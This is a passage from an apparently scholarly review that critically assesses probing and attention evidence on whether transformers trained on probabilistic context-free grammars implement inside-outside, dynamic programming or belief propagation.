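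$$\text{tar}(i,j)=\frac{\max_A \mu(A,i,j)}{\max_{i',j'}\max_A \mu(A,i',j')}$$

The denominator equals the probability of the sentence, because no marginal can exceed that probability and the start symbol over the whole sentence reaches it. The target is therefore the probability, given all the words, that the most likely symbol covers the span. In "x x y", the target is 0.442 for "x x" and 0.558 for "x y". Because the target counts only the most likely symbol, it can be smaller than the probability that the span is a phrase of any kind.

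The table shows the Pearson correlation between the probes' outputs and the targets on PTB sentences, for the model with 12 layers and 12 heads. Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line.

| Words in the span | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | .88 | .79 | .69 | .62 | .51 |
| Two-layer probe | .93 | .90 | .86 | .79 | .77 |

A linear fit on the two-layer probe's output explains about 86% of the variation in the targets for two-word spans and about 59% for ten-word spans. With the linear probe, the figure for ten-word spans is only 26%.

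The two-layer probe's advantage is consistent with the constructed networks, where a linear probe couldn't recover the marginals either. But extra capacity helps a probe on many tasks, so the gap is weak evidence that the trained models store the probabilities the same way. Probing for α and β individually would be a more direct test, but the published experiments cover only the marginals.

### A high correlation from rough information

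Most spans in a sentence are almost certainly not phrases, so their targets are very close to zero, and the correlation depends mainly on the few spans with large targets. Zhao and colleagues also computed Spearman's correlation, which compares only the rank order of the spans. It was much lower, at .71 for two words, .59 for five and .43 for ten.

They explain the difference by the cluster of points near zero, whose order is very hard to predict. This seems right, and for word prediction it hardly matters whether an unlikely phrase has a probability of 0.0001 or 0.001. They prefer Pearson's correlation because it reflects how well the influential spans are predicted.

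A network that stored 1 for each span in the single best tree and 0 for all others would probably also produce values that correlate well with the marginals, since most targets are near 0 and many of the rest are near 1. For "x x y" it would store 1 and 0 instead of 0.558 and 0.442. Distinguishing graded probabilities from a yes-or-no decision would require looking at ambiguous spans separately, or checking whether the probe still predicts the marginal once the best tree is known. The reported results include neither test.

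Parley's probes of GPT-style models leave the same question open because they predict the tree's actual hidden symbols, in sentences that nearly always allow only one tree shape.

### What extra layers add

Comparing the six models is another way to judge the correlations. All figures below come from two-layer probes, with tree scores measured on synthetic text and correlations on the PTB.

| Layers | Heads | Perplexity | Tree F1 | Correlation, 2 words | Correlation, 10 words |
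|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 110.6 | 64.8 | .88 | .68 |
| 3 | 12 | 105.8 | 72.6 | .91 | .75 |
| 6 | 12 | 104.6 | 73.6 | .92 | .78 |
| 12 | 12 | 106.7 | 73.7 | .93 | .77 |
| 12 | 24 | 104.5 | 73.3 | .92 | .73 |
| 12 | 3 | 117.4 | 62.6 | .88 | .61 |

The one-layer model is the most informative case because it can't combine small phrases into larger ones step by step. Information passes between words only once. The construction needs nine layers just for the inside probabilities of ten-word spans, yet the one-layer model reaches a correlation of .68 on those spans. Simpler cues, such as the kinds of words at and around the ends of the span, must therefore account for much of the headline figure of .77. The one-layer model's tree score is also only two points above the baseline of three adjacent words.

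Going from one layer to three raises the tree score by 8 points and the ten-word correlation by .07. Of the gains in these results, this one is the most likely to reflect real hierarchical processing. Going to six layers adds little more, and going to twelve adds nothing visible. Small differences in the correlations are weak evidence, because Zhao and colleagues report some correlations twice, and the two values for the one-layer model on five-word spans are .70 and .64.

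The plateau is also evidence that the trained models don't follow the construction's schedule, in which each additional layer handles spans one word longer. A model that worked this way would keep improving on ten-word spans well beyond its third layer. The trained models could still be running a faster approximation that handles many lengths at once.

The model with 12 layers but only 3 heads has poor perplexity and poor probe scores. The computation might need many heads, as the constructions do, but the cause could equally be a training problem. With only one model per size, it isn't possible to tell which.

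### Tests with random labels

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on random ones. On the hidden states of ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe identified 97.2% of parts of speech and a probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units identified 97.3%. On random labels, the linear probe scored 71.2% and the larger one 92.8%. The larger probe could therefore have memorised most of the answers, which its accuracy on parts of speech alone would not reveal. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy. The 16 units that Zhao and colleagues chose are consistent with this finding.

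For the marginals, they gave each pair of words a random number between 0 and 1 and trained the probe to predict that number from the first and last words of the span. The table shows the correlations with these random labels and the resulting selectivity.

| Words in the span | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, random labels | .62 | .55 | .53 | .60 | .58 |
| Linear probe, selectivity | .26 | .24 | .16 | .02 | −.07 |
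| Two-layer probe, random labels | .66 | .66 | .69 | .66 | .68 |
| Two-layer probe, selectivity | .27 | .24 | .17 | .13 | .09 |

Both probes pass the test on short spans. On ten-word spans, the linear probe did better on random numbers than on real marginals, and the two-layer probe did only slightly better on the real marginals. Zhao and colleagues write that the two-layer probe is more selective at every length, consistent with its higher sensitivity. But in their figures, the two probes tie at three words and are almost equal at two and four, so the two-layer probe has a clear advantage only on longer spans. Even there, a selectivity of .09 is small, and longer spans matter most to the question because local cues work best on short ones.

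Low selectivity means that the probe's success can't be attributed with confidence to the structure in question, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains in a survey of interpretability methods. It doesn't show that the information is missing. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) raises the more basic objection that the best possible model for a control task is a pure memoriser, so the control may have little in common with the real task.

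The control correlations are also puzzling. Hewitt and Liang note that a probe can predict a random label only for words that appeared in its training data. Pairs of words repeat much less often than single words, especially pairs nine positions apart, and no probe could predict the random number assigned to a new pair. A correlation of .68 is therefore surprisingly high for a network with 16 hidden units. Zhao and colleagues don't say how many test pairs also occurred in training. Until someone repeats this control, the selectivity figures for long spans are hard to interpret as evidence either way.

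For the tree probe, the control gave each word a random label from −1, 0 and +1. The linear probe had its highest selectivity at layer 9, where it predicted 80.1% of the real labels and 59.5% of the random ones, a difference of 20.6 points. The two-layer probe's selectivity peaked at 16.2 points, at layer 6. At layer 0, both probes predicted the random labels better than the real ones.

Selectivity rose from layer 1 to layer 9 because the linear probe's accuracy on real labels rose by 4.1 points while its accuracy on random labels fell by 8.2. So two-thirds of the increase came from the word's identity becoming harder to decode. Hewitt and Liang saw a similar pattern in ELMo, where part-of-speech probes on the second layer were more selective than those on the first despite being slightly less accurate. High selectivity in the upper layers makes memorisation less plausible, but it isn't a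 sign that those layers encode more about the tree.

### From synthetic sentences to English

Another way to find out whether a probe has memorised its training data is to test it on different data. Zhao and colleagues trained the two-layer marginal probe on synthetic sentences and tested it on the PTB, where its correlations were only slightly lower than on synthetic sentences. They conclude that the probe isn't overfitting.

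The transfer result is better evidence than selectivity in one respect, because it tests whether the probe trained on marginals relies on memorised cases, while a control task measures only what a probe could memorise. A probe that had stored the marginals of particular synthetic word pairs shouldn't do nearly as well on real sentences. The transfer result therefore makes plain memorisation unlikely for ten-word spans, where selectivity is low.

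It does not rule out local shortcuts, though. The grammar was learned from the PTB, so the two kinds of text have similar vocabulary and short-range patterns, and the same grammar supplies the target marginals for both. A rule of thumb about which words tend to begin and end phrases would also transfer.

The tree probes provide a rough check on this. When Zhao and colleagues replaced PTB training sentences with synthetic ones, the two-layer probe's F1 on the PTB fell from 71.3 to 67.0, while the baseline of three adjacent words fell further, from 63.9 to 57.0. The additional information in the deeper layers thus carried over at least as well as the local cues did, as we would expect if it concerned sentence structure. No such baseline exists for the marginals. A layer-0 probe given the words just inside and just outside each end of the span would show how much of the .77 local cues can explain.

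### Where the heads look

To learn something about how the networks compute, Zhao and colleagues also measured how far each attention head looks. For a sentence of L words in which a head gives weight A(i,j) from position i to position j, the average attended distance is

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i,j}|i-j|\,A(i,j)$$

They computed this for the models with 3, 6 and 12 layers. In all three, several first-layer heads had an average distance below 3. The distances generally grew in later layers, and some heads averaged above 12. The pattern was nearly the same on synthetic sentences and on the PTB.

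Zhao and colleagues see a partial match with their construction, whose inside pass also moves from short spans to long ones. But they acknowledge that it can't explain why heads in a single trained layer cover very different distances, since all heads in a layer of the construction work on spans of the same length. In the first construction, the distances would also shrink again in the second half, as the outside pass returns from long spans to single words, but they describe no such reversal.

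Average attention distance is a crude measure. In a 24-word sentence, a head that spreads its attention evenly over all words has an average distance of about 8. One that divides its attention between the first and last words has an average of about 12, as Zhao and colleagues point out. Neither pattern need involve phrases. A transformer that gathered local context first and sentence-wide context later would also show growing distances, whatever it did with the information.

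The models may therefore produce the same correlations by a mechanism quite unlike inside-outside, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) compared 32 English transformer models and found that the syntactic features probes extracted from a model didn't predict how well it handled specific grammatical constructions. A probe can find structure that has little influence on a model's behaviour. Only an intervention on the hidden states can establish whether the marginals contribute to predicting the masked word.

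## GPT models trained on long, ambiguous synthetic grammars

On grammars derived from English, a few neighbouring words reveal much of the tree, so a probe can do fairly well on a network that does little parsing. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by designing artificial grammars in which neighbouring words are poor clues. They trained GPT models on these grammars and concluded that the models learn something close to dynamic programming. They have strong evidence that the hidden states encode the correct tree, but weaker evidence about how the network finds it, and they didn't test for the probabilities that inside-outside computes.

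### Three words and seven levels

Each grammar has seven levels of symbols. Level 1 has only the start symbol, levels 2 to 6 have three non-terminals each, and level 7 has the words 1, 2 and 3. Every rule replaces a symbol with two or three symbols from the next level, so sentences have between 64 and 729 words. All the rules for a symbol are equally likely.

Allen-Zhu and Li built five such grammars of increasing difficulty. In the easiest, each non-terminal has two rules. In the hardest, which they call cfg3f, each has three or four, and the median sentence has 247 words. These are the rules for the level-6 symbols of cfg3f, here renamed P, Q and R:

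| Symbol | Possible expansions |
|---|---|
| P | 2 2 1; 3 2 2; 3 1 2; 3 2 |
| Q | 3 1 1; 1 2; 3 3 1 |
| R | 1 2 1; 3 3; 1 1 |

Suppose a sentence contains "3 3 1 2". This could be an R (3 3) followed by a Q (1 2), or a Q (3 3 1) followed by a 2 that opens a P. The first 3 could also be the end of an earlier R, with 3 1 2 forming a P. Similar ambiguities arise at every level. A whole sentence usually has only one possible tree, but a parser may have to combine evidence from distant words to find it.

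### Why an English grammar was too easy

For comparison, Allen-Zhu and Li derived a grammar from the Penn Treebank, with parts of speech in place of words. A GPT with 135,000 parameters generated grammatical sentences about 95% of the time, and one with 1.3 million parameters reached 99%, although models this small failed on cfg3f.

They give two reasons. The English sentences averaged 28 words, compared with more than 200 for the artificial grammars. English categories are also informative locally. For example, an adverb followed by an adjective always belongs to an adjective phrase in the English grammar, so a parser can identify the phrase without looking further. Having many symbols makes a grammar easier for the same reason, and two other seven-level grammars, with up to 81 symbols on a level, were extremely easy to learn.

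Allen-Zhu and Li also simplified the English grammar. To save computing time, they dropped every rule that occurred fewer than 50 times, leaving 44 symbols and 156 rules. On Jumelet and Zuidema's far larger English-based grammar, a small GPT-2 fell clearly short of exact prediction. So the easy result applies to the common rules of English syntax rather than to English-based grammars in general.

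### How well the models predict

The main models have the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and 86 million parameters. The standard version receives each word's absolute position as part of its input. Two newer variants use either relative attention or rotary embeddings, which make attention depend on the distance between words. Each model trained on 4.9 billion words of freshly sampled text. Allen-Zhu and Li ran each experiment only once, so small differences between models may be noise.

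They first had the models write sentences from scratch or complete a 50-word beginning, and used dynamic programming to check whether the result was grammatical. A single wrong word among hundreds counted as a failure. The relative and rotary models were nearly perfect even on the hardest grammars, but the standard GPT did not learn the two hardest ones well.

They also measured the average Kullback–Leibler divergence per word between the grammar's next-word distribution and the model's. On cfg3f it was 0.00455 for the standard GPT and 0.00043 for the GPT with relative attention. For scale, the rules of cfg3f imply that guessing uniformly among the three words would give a divergence of about 0.36.

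Over a 250-word sentence, these figures add up to about 1.1 for the standard GPT and 0.11 for relative attention. A model with total divergence D must generate grammatical sentences at least a fraction e⁻ᴰ of the time, because the true distribution gives ungrammatical sentences no probability. If the reported figures use natural logarithms, this minimum is about a third for the standard GPT and about 90% for relative attention.

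The totals also allow a rough test of whether the predictions depend on the top of the tree. The start symbol of cfg3f has four rules. Three begin with the same level-2 symbol, and the fourth begins with a different one and continues in a way that no other rule does. The first phrase is about 100 words long, and a model that ignored its symbol would lose about 0.56 per sentence in its later predictions. The relative-attention model's total divergence is much smaller than that, so its predictions must depend on information about this symbol. The standard GPT could reach its score without using that information.

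### A probe that reads every position

To look for the tree inside the network, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a probe to name the symbol above each word on each level. The probe's output for position i is

$$G_i(x)=\sum_{r=1}^{16}\sum_{k} w_{r,i\to k}\; f_r\big(E_k(x)\big)$$

Here Eₖ(x) is the final-layer hidden state at position k, and each fᵣ is a linear function that gives a score to every non-terminal. The weights w look like attention weights, but they depend only on the positions i and k, not on the sentence, so for a given i the probe is linear in the hidden states. It can't search a sentence for the end of a phrase and then read the state there, and it can't multiply information from two positions.

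The probe's unusual form keeps it small. An unrestricted linear probe would need about 393,000 weights for every score at every position, because it would take as input the states at all 512 positions, each with 768 numbers.

The table gives the probe's percent accuracy on cfg3f. The lengths are average phrase lengths calculated from the grammar's rules. DeBERTa is a masked model of the same size that also uses relative attention.

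| | Level 6 (2.5 words) | Level 5 (7 words) | Level 4 (18 words) | Level 3 (43 words) | Level 2 (100 words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 71.3 | 49.9 | 44.6 | 59.1 | 68.6 |
| DeBERTa | 100 | 99.6 | 96.3 | 84.0 | 77.5 |
| GPT, absolute positions | 100 | 97.6 | 94.3 | 88.4 | 85.9 |
| GPT, relative attention | 100 | 97.5 | 94.8 | 92.9 | 93.5 |
| GPT, rotary embeddings | 100 | 97.7 | 95.2 | 93.3 | 94.2 |
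| GPT, fixed uniform attention | 100 | 98.2 | 95.8 | 93.2 | 93.5 |

The untrained network scores 68.6%, so level 2 is partly predictable without any parsing. For instance, the first phrase has the same symbol in three out of four sentences. The standard GPT, at 85.9%, scores about 17 points higher than the untrained network, and the GPT with relative attention scores 25 points higher.

Memorisation is unlikely to explain gains at the upper levels, because the probe was trained and tested on new sentences, and phrases of 100 words almost never repeat. The probe could also recover the symbols when the trees were not perfectly layered. Allen-Zhu and Li showed this with a second family of grammars, whose one-symbol rules put words at different depths.

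### Why the information sits at the ends of phrases

The full probe combines hidden states from the whole sentence, including those after the word being probed. A high score therefore means that the states together contain the tree, but the model may not have had that information when it processed the word. At a phrase's first word, a GPT can't identify most of the symbols above that word because it hasn't yet processed the rest of the phrase.

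Allen-Zhu and Li therefore restricted the probe to the hidden state at a single position, or to that state and its two neighbours. The restricted probe could still read a phrase's symbol accurately at the phrase's last word. In a left-to-right model, this is the first position where the hidden state can depend on the whole phrase, so it is a natural place to store the symbol. Zhao and colleagues' second construction likewise stores a span's inside probabilities at its last word.

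Even at the last word of a phrase, a model may not be able to determine that the phrase has ended. After "3 3", an R may be complete or a Q may still need a 1. If the next word is 1, both readings remain possible, because that 1 could complete the Q or begin a new phrase. Allen-Zhu and Li acknowledge that a model may have to read one or more words past the end of a phrase to determine where it ended.

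They trained another probe to predict whether each word ends a phrase on a given level. On level 2 of cfg3f, it scored 99.7% for the standard GPT and 99.8% for relative attention. These scores are only slightly higher than the untrained network's 99.4%, and always answering "no" would score about 99%, because only about 1% of words end a level-2 phrase. At 99.8% accuracy, the probe makes one error in every two 250-word sentences, while a sentence has on average only 1.5 level-2 boundaries before its end. The evidence for boundaries is much better on level 6, where almost 40% of words end a phrase and the trained models scored 100%.

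### The order across layers and training steps

When Allen-Zhu and Li applied the full probe to each layer, it could recover symbols near the words from early layers but symbols near the root only from later ones. This is consistent with the network building large phrases from small ones, and it matches the order Parley found in three-level grammars.

The same order appeared during training. After 2,500 of the 100,000 steps, the probe's accuracy on the standard GPT was 99.5% for level 6, but its accuracy for levels 3 and 2 was 59.9% and 68.7%, almost the same as on the untrained network. These rose to about 88% and 86% by the end. The GPT with relative attention improved faster, reaching 87.8% on level 2 after 15,000 steps, when the standard GPT was at 71.7%.

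The lower levels kept improving while the model learned the higher ones. In the standard GPT, accuracy on level 4 rose from 87.5% after 15,000 steps to about 94% at the end. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute this to "backward feature correction", in which the training signal from deeper layers improves the features in earlier layers. The curves fit this explanation, but the lower levels could also have kept improving because the model had not finished learning them. Distinguishing the two explanations would require freezing the early layers partway through training.

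### Attention after subtracting distance

If a model combines phrases by dynamic programming, its attention should connect the ends of those phrases. The raw attention weights mostly reflected distance, with some heads attending to nearby words and others to distant ones. Since neighbouring phrase ends are often close together, a preference for short distances could look like a preference for phrase ends.

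Allen-Zhu and Li removed this effect by calculating the average weight that each head h in each layer l gives to words at each distance p. They then subtracted that average from every individual weight:

$$B_{l,h,j\to i}(x)=A_{l,h,j\to i}(x)-\overline{A}_{l,h,j-i}$$

For example, if a head gives 5% of its attention on average to the word three positions back, but 8% in one case, B is 3 percentage points in that case.

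The remaining attention was strongest towards words at phrase ends and fell off sharply one position to either side. It was stronger still when the attending word also ended a phrase. Among earlier phrase ends, the nearest one on each level of the tree received the most attention, and different layers of the model specialised in different levels. The model had therefore learned to attend according to the tree as well as distance.

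The subtraction leaves averages over many sentences, so it can detect a small preference. It doesn't show how much of what a head does depends on phrase ends, or whether the model would predict less accurately without this attention.

### From storage and lookup to dynamic programming

Allen-Zhu and Li interpret the information at phrase ends as the stored partial results of dynamic programming, and attention between those ends as looking them up.

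The hardest grammar has a level-5 symbol, here called T, with a rule T→R Q. If "3 3 1 2" is a T, the hidden state at the second word can record that an R ended there, and the state at the fourth word can record that a Q ended there. To recognise the T, the model has to combine the two records at the fourth word, so it has to look up the state at the second word, the nearest earlier place where a phrase on the same level ended.

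Generating the next word requires a second table, which records the symbols that can follow the words so far. The grammar also has a rule that expands a level-4 symbol U into T and a third symbol, V. If a T has just ended and a U could have started where the T did, V can come next. The evidence that a U could have started there is at the end of the preceding phrase, which may be on a higher level. A model that performs this step should therefore attend between phrase ends on different levels, a pattern Allen-Zhu and Li also observed.

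They argue only that every version of the parsing algorithm requires this kind of storage and lookup, and they don't claim to have identified a particular algorithm. There are many versions because a parser can process the table in exponentially many orders and skip entries it doesn't need. The claim is hard to refute because many different attention patterns would be compatible with at least one version.

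In the abstract of the 2025 journal version of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li write that attention patterns align closely with the information flow of such algorithms. This describes the evidence well. A more specific test would compare attention weights with the probability of each possible split, since the two should be proportional in Zhao and colleagues' second construction.

### A model with fixed attention

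Allen-Zhu and Li included one of the models mainly to study the value of position, but it can also be used to test the argument. Its attention weights are fixed in advance and are the same for every sentence, so it can't direct attention to phrase ends. In each of its 12 layers, eight heads average the hidden states over windows of 1, 3, 7 and so on up to 255 words.

The probe predicted the model's level-2 symbols with 93.5% accuracy, the same as with relative attention and nearly 8 points better than with the standard GPT. On levels 4 to 6, its accuracy matched or slightly exceeded that with relative attention. A model therefore doesn't need attention to phrase ends to encode the tree. The feed-forward networks can apparently encode it if each layer supplies them with averages over several distances.

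The probe results can't support the dynamic-programming account of attention, because a model without such attention produces the same results. A model could still use dynamic programming in another form, with fixed windows instead of lookups.

Attention that responds to the words seems to help with prediction. The fixed model generated better sentences than the standard GPT but worse ones than the model with relative attention. Relative attention may do better because it can attend to phrase ends, but the experiment doesn't separate this from other uses of word-dependent attention. The fixed model also has wider hidden states (1,024 numbers) and fewer heads, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

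Allen-Zhu (2025), a later part of the *Physics of Language Models* series, followed up on the success of simple averaging with "Canon layers", which add to each hidden state a weighted combination of that state and the three before it. These layers improved results on longer versions of the grammars, with sentences of 200 to 1,000 words. Transformers with Canon layers still struggled on the longest version, which has one more level than cfg3f. All models in the study had the same limited training budget, so the failures may reflect slow learning.

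### The correct tree is not a table of probabilities

Allen-Zhu and Li call what they found the "backbone" of the dynamic-programming table, meaning the entries that belong to the correct tree. The tree for a 250-word sentence of cfg3f has about 160 phrases, while the full inside table has roughly 130,000 entries, counting only combinations of symbol and span whose lengths the rules allow.

The backbone also differs from inside probabilities in that it only records which phrases are in the correct tree. In "3 3 1 2", with R Q as the correct reading, the backbone contains an R over the first two words, a Q over the last two and a T over all four. The inside algorithm gives these phrases probabilities of 1/3, 1/3 and 1/27. It also gives a probability of 1/4 to a P over "3 1 2" and 1/3 to a Q over "3 3 1", though neither is in the tree. The experiments don't test whether the hidden states contain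 the rejected phrases or any of these probabilities.

The choice of grammars makes it hard to tell whether the models encode a parse tree or span probabilities. When a sentence has only one tree, each span marginal divided by the sentence's probability is either 0 or 1, so a list of the correct phrases contains the same information. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained models on grammars whose sentences often have several trees, but they left these out of the probing experiments because the correct symbols weren't unique. The inside-outside algorithm could have supplied probabilities between 0 and 1 as probing targets for these sentences.

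A left-to-right model can't compute the outside probabilities of a full sentence, but it could compute prefix probabilities from the inside probabilities of finished phrases. Allen-Zhu and Li note that the probabilistic version of their second table would require similar lookups, but they don't probe for that version.

Still, a model with only yes-or-no entries couldn't match the next-word distribution this closely, because those entries give only the possible next words, not their probabilities. The relative-attention model must therefore compute graded quantities somewhere, and some of them plausibly resemble inside or prefix probabilities.

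Parley's task is a special case in which a left-to-right model can use an outside probability, because only the last word is missing. The model sees everything outside that word, and the outside pass needs only the spans that end with it. But Parley didn't probe for the intermediate outside probabilities either.

Several later papers describe the 2023 findings in stronger terms. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) cites them, together with those of Zhao and colleagues, as showing that transformers approximately implement the inside algorithm. Jerad and colleagues write that the models simulate a dynamic program over symbol-span pairs, which is closer to the experiments because they concern symbols and spans rather than sums of probabilities. Nandakumar and colleagues present their hand-built transformer as a formal version of the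 findings because its neurons store the same yes-or-no entries. Their construction establishes that a transformer can work this way, but the fixed-attention model encodes the tree without word-dependent lookups, so a transformer doesn't need them for that.

### Do masked models learn deep grammars less well?

On cfg3f, DeBERTa was slightly ahead of the GPT models on levels 4 and 5 but 16 points behind relative attention on level 2. When the probe could read only the state at a phrase's end, the upper levels were also hard to recover.

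Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that masked training is poorly suited to deep grammars. They argue that a model can fill in a missing word by matching patterns in roughly the 20 words around it, so training gives it little reason to analyse the whole sentence. Phrase lengths in cfg3f support this argument. DeBERTa does about as well as GPT as far as level 4, where phrases average 18 words, but does worse on level 3, where they average 43.

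A plausible reason for the difference between the two kinds of training is that a GPT at the start of a new 100-word phrase can use only the earlier words to predict what kind of phrase is coming, while a masked model can also use the words after the gap. These later words usually identify the local structure directly. The exact masked prediction still depends on the whole sentence through the outside probabilities, but distant words may change it very little.

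The results on the other four grammars fit this explanation less well. All five grammars have the same depth and broadly similar sentence lengths, so nearby words should be just as sufficient in each. Yet on the three easiest, the probe recovered level-2 symbols from DeBERTa with at least 99.4% accuracy. On the third grammar, DeBERTa scored 100% on level 2 and 99.7% on level 3, compared with 100% and 99.0% for relative attention. DeBERTa did poorly only on the two hardest grammars, where each symbol has three or four rules. Masked training can therefore lead a model to encode deep trees, at least when each symbol has few enough rules.

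Part of the gap may come from DeBERTa receiving less feedback, because masked training scored only 15% of the words in each pass. If both kinds of model trained for the same number of steps, DeBERTa received about as much feedback as the GPT models did in their first 15,000 steps. The probe's accuracy on level 2 was 87.8% for the relative-attention GPT at 15,000 steps and 77.5% for the finished DeBERTa. By this rough measure, less feedback explains about a third of the 16-point gap.

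The low scores at phrase ends are weak evidence because a masked model attends in both directions, so it could store a phrase's symbol at the phrase's start, in its middle or across all of its words. The full probe is the fairer comparison because it can read all of these positions.

Researchers could test this explanation directly by calculating the exact masked predictions from 20 surrounding words and from the full sentence, then comparing DeBERTa's loss with the loss of each. Allen-Zhu and Li report neither calculation. If these two optimal losses were nearly equal, masked training would provide almost no incentive to learn the grammar's upper levels. If they differed clearly, DeBERTa's failure would be due to how it learned rather than to the task.

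A model can also fit the data without learning a tree. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which both a tree-based grammar and a simpler model without a hierarchy could explain the training text. Transformers did not consistently learn the tree-based grammar. Allen-Zhu and Li's grammars make such alternatives difficult to find, which may be one reason the correct symbols are so easy to read from their models.

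## Masked prediction on trees of fixed shape

A model trained on an ordinary PCFG has to find where phrases begin and end and which symbol covers each one. Garnier-Brun and colleagues removed the first task by giving every sentence the same tree shape. This reduces inside-outside to a simpler algorithm, belief propagation, and allows a much closer comparison between a trained masked model and the exact calculation.

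### Inside-outside without split points

With a known tree shape, each phrase has only one possible split, so the sum over split points disappears from the inside recursion. For a node v with left child l and right child r, the recursion becomes

$$\alpha_v(A)=\sum_{B,C}\Pr(A\to B\,C)\;\alpha_l(B)\;\alpha_r(C)$$

A 16-word sentence has 136 spans and 680 combinations of start, end and split point. A balanced binary tree over the same words has 31 nodes, 15 of which have two children. Computation on a fixed tree therefore grows in proportion to sentence length, rather than to its cube.

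Belief propagation computes these quantities as messages along the branches of the tree. An upward message lists a node's inside probabilities, one per symbol, rescaled to sum to 1. After the upward pass reaches the root, a downward pass computes the outside probabilities, which are also rescaled. The rescaling avoids the extremely small numbers that would be a problem in Zhao and colleagues' construction. A masked word contributes a uniform upward message, and the downward message that reaches it gives the prediction.

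In the three-word grammar, if "x ? y" always had the shape x (? y), the hidden word would be x with probability 0.822. If it always had the shape (x ?) y, the probability would be 0.9. The original grammar allows both shapes, so the correct probability, 0.855, is an average of the two, weighted by how probable each shape is given the visible words. A network trained on a single shape doesn't have to learn this weighting.

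### A language in which every string is possible

Garnier-Brun and colleagues generate their sentences from balanced binary trees of depth 4, with 16 leaves. Words and hidden symbols share a vocabulary of four symbols. These form 16 ordered pairs, and each symbol can produce four of them, with randomly chosen probabilities. The same rules apply at every level. No two symbols can produce the same pair, so a complete sentence has only one possible tree, which can be worked out from the leaves up to the root.

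The four symbols can together produce all 16 pairs, so every string of 16 symbols is a possible sentence, which gives about 4.3 billion sentences. A masked symbol can therefore always be any of the four, and a network that stored only which symbols are possible would do no better than chance. In this respect the task is a better test of graded probabilities than the grammars on which Allen-Zhu and Li probed their models.

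The network was a standard masked transformer with four blocks, matching the depth of the tree. Each block had one attention head, and the hidden states had 128 dimensions. It had the usual softmax and layer normalisation, which Zhao and colleagues' constructions lack. The main experiments used 131,072 or 262,144 training sentences, at most one in 16,000 of the possible strings, and masked one symbol at a time. Training on this task took roughly a thousand passes over the data.

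Garnier-Brun and colleagues also trained networks to predict the root symbol of a complete sentence. Training took only about ten passes, because each label is the symbol at the top of the tree.

### Filtering out the upper levels

A masked model could come close to the exact predictions by relying on cues that usually agree with the tree. To test for this, Garnier-Brun and colleagues made versions of the data without part of the tree's structure, a procedure they call filtering. At filter level k, they draw the 2ᵏ nodes at depth k independently of one another, given the root. Each node keeps the probabilities it would have in the full model, and the tree below it is generated as usual.

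For example, take a tree with a single level, whose root produces the pair (1, 2) with probability 0.6 or (2, 1) with probability 0.4. In the full data, a 2 on the left guarantees a 1 on the right. Filtering draws the two sides independently, so the right side is 2 with probability 0.6 whatever the left side is, and the pairs (1, 1) and (2, 2) also occur.

| Filter level k | Nodes drawn independently, given the root | Leaves in each correlated block | Steps of belief propagation |
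|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full tree) | none | 16 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 1 | 2 |

Each filter level has its own exact algorithm, here called BPₖ. Testing a network at a different level from the one it was trained on helps show whether it has learned that algorithm. In the one-level example, given a 2 on the left, BP₀ predicts a 1 on the right with certainty. On filtered data this prediction is correct only 40% of the time, while the best guess would be correct 60% of the time. A network that has learned BP₀ should make the same mistake. A network that relied on some other regularity would probably make different errors, because filtering breaks the usual agreement between nearby and distant words.

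### Matching the algorithm where it is wrong

The networks passed this test. Those trained on filtered data to predict the root matched the accuracy of the BPₖ for their filter level when tested on the full data, and the one trained on the full data matched the accuracy of BP₀ on every filtered version. The masked model trained on the full data also matched BP₀'s accuracy at every filter level.

Two predictors can be equally accurate but make mistakes on different sentences, so Garnier-Brun and colleagues also compared the masked model's full probabilities with the exact ones. The two matched closely on 10,000 sentences from the training distribution. On strings of uniformly random symbols, they were still highly correlated, but with more scatter.

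The random strings are a useful check against memorisation because at most one in 16,000 of them can have appeared in the training data, whereas sentences drawn from the grammar favour common patterns that may recur. Garnier-Brun and colleagues attribute the scatter to how atypical these strings are. That is plausible, but belief propagation is exact on every string, so the network has learned an approximation that works best on the kind of data it was trained on.

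They also call the calibration remarkable, since the training data contains only the correct symbol for each gap and never its probability. But the masked-word loss already rewards predicting the true probabilities, so it is more impressive that the predictions generalise so well from so few sentences.

The match is good evidence that the network computes nearly the same function as belief propagation. Garnier-Brun and colleagues also take it, especially on unfamiliar inputs, as evidence that the network's computation is equivalent to exact inference, but other procedures compute the same function. For instance, with one masked word and unambiguous rules, the sentence can be completed in only four ways, each with a single tree. A network could compute the probability of each completion and compare them, without a separate downward pass.

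### The staircase

Garnier-Brun and colleagues also measured how far the masked model's predictions were from those of BP₄, BP₃, BP₂, BP₁ and BP₀ during training. The predictions aligned with each algorithm in turn, beginning with BP₄, which ignores all correlations except those through the root. The model's accuracy on the different test sets changed in steps, which Garnier-Brun and colleagues describe as a staircase.

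Accuracy falls in some of these steps. When a network was trained to predict the root of full trees, its accuracy first rose on all the test sets, then fell towards that of BP₀ on the most heavily filtered ones, because the network had begun to rely on long-range correlations that those sentences lack. Partway through training, then, the network behaves much like an exact algorithm for a simpler grammar that it was never trained on. This is stronger evidence of bottom-up learning than a gradual rise in probe accuracy, because each stage can be compared with a specific set of predictions.

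### Attention blocks and ancestor probes

The attention maps changed with the range of the correlations in the data. For a model trained on fully filtered data, the average map was nearly uniform. At k = 3, attention concentrated on neighbouring leaves, and with less filtering it formed larger blocks, about as wide as the correlated blocks in the data. In the models trained on full or nearly full trees, earlier layers attended over short distances and later layers over longer ones. This fits an upward pass that combines two words, then four, and so on.

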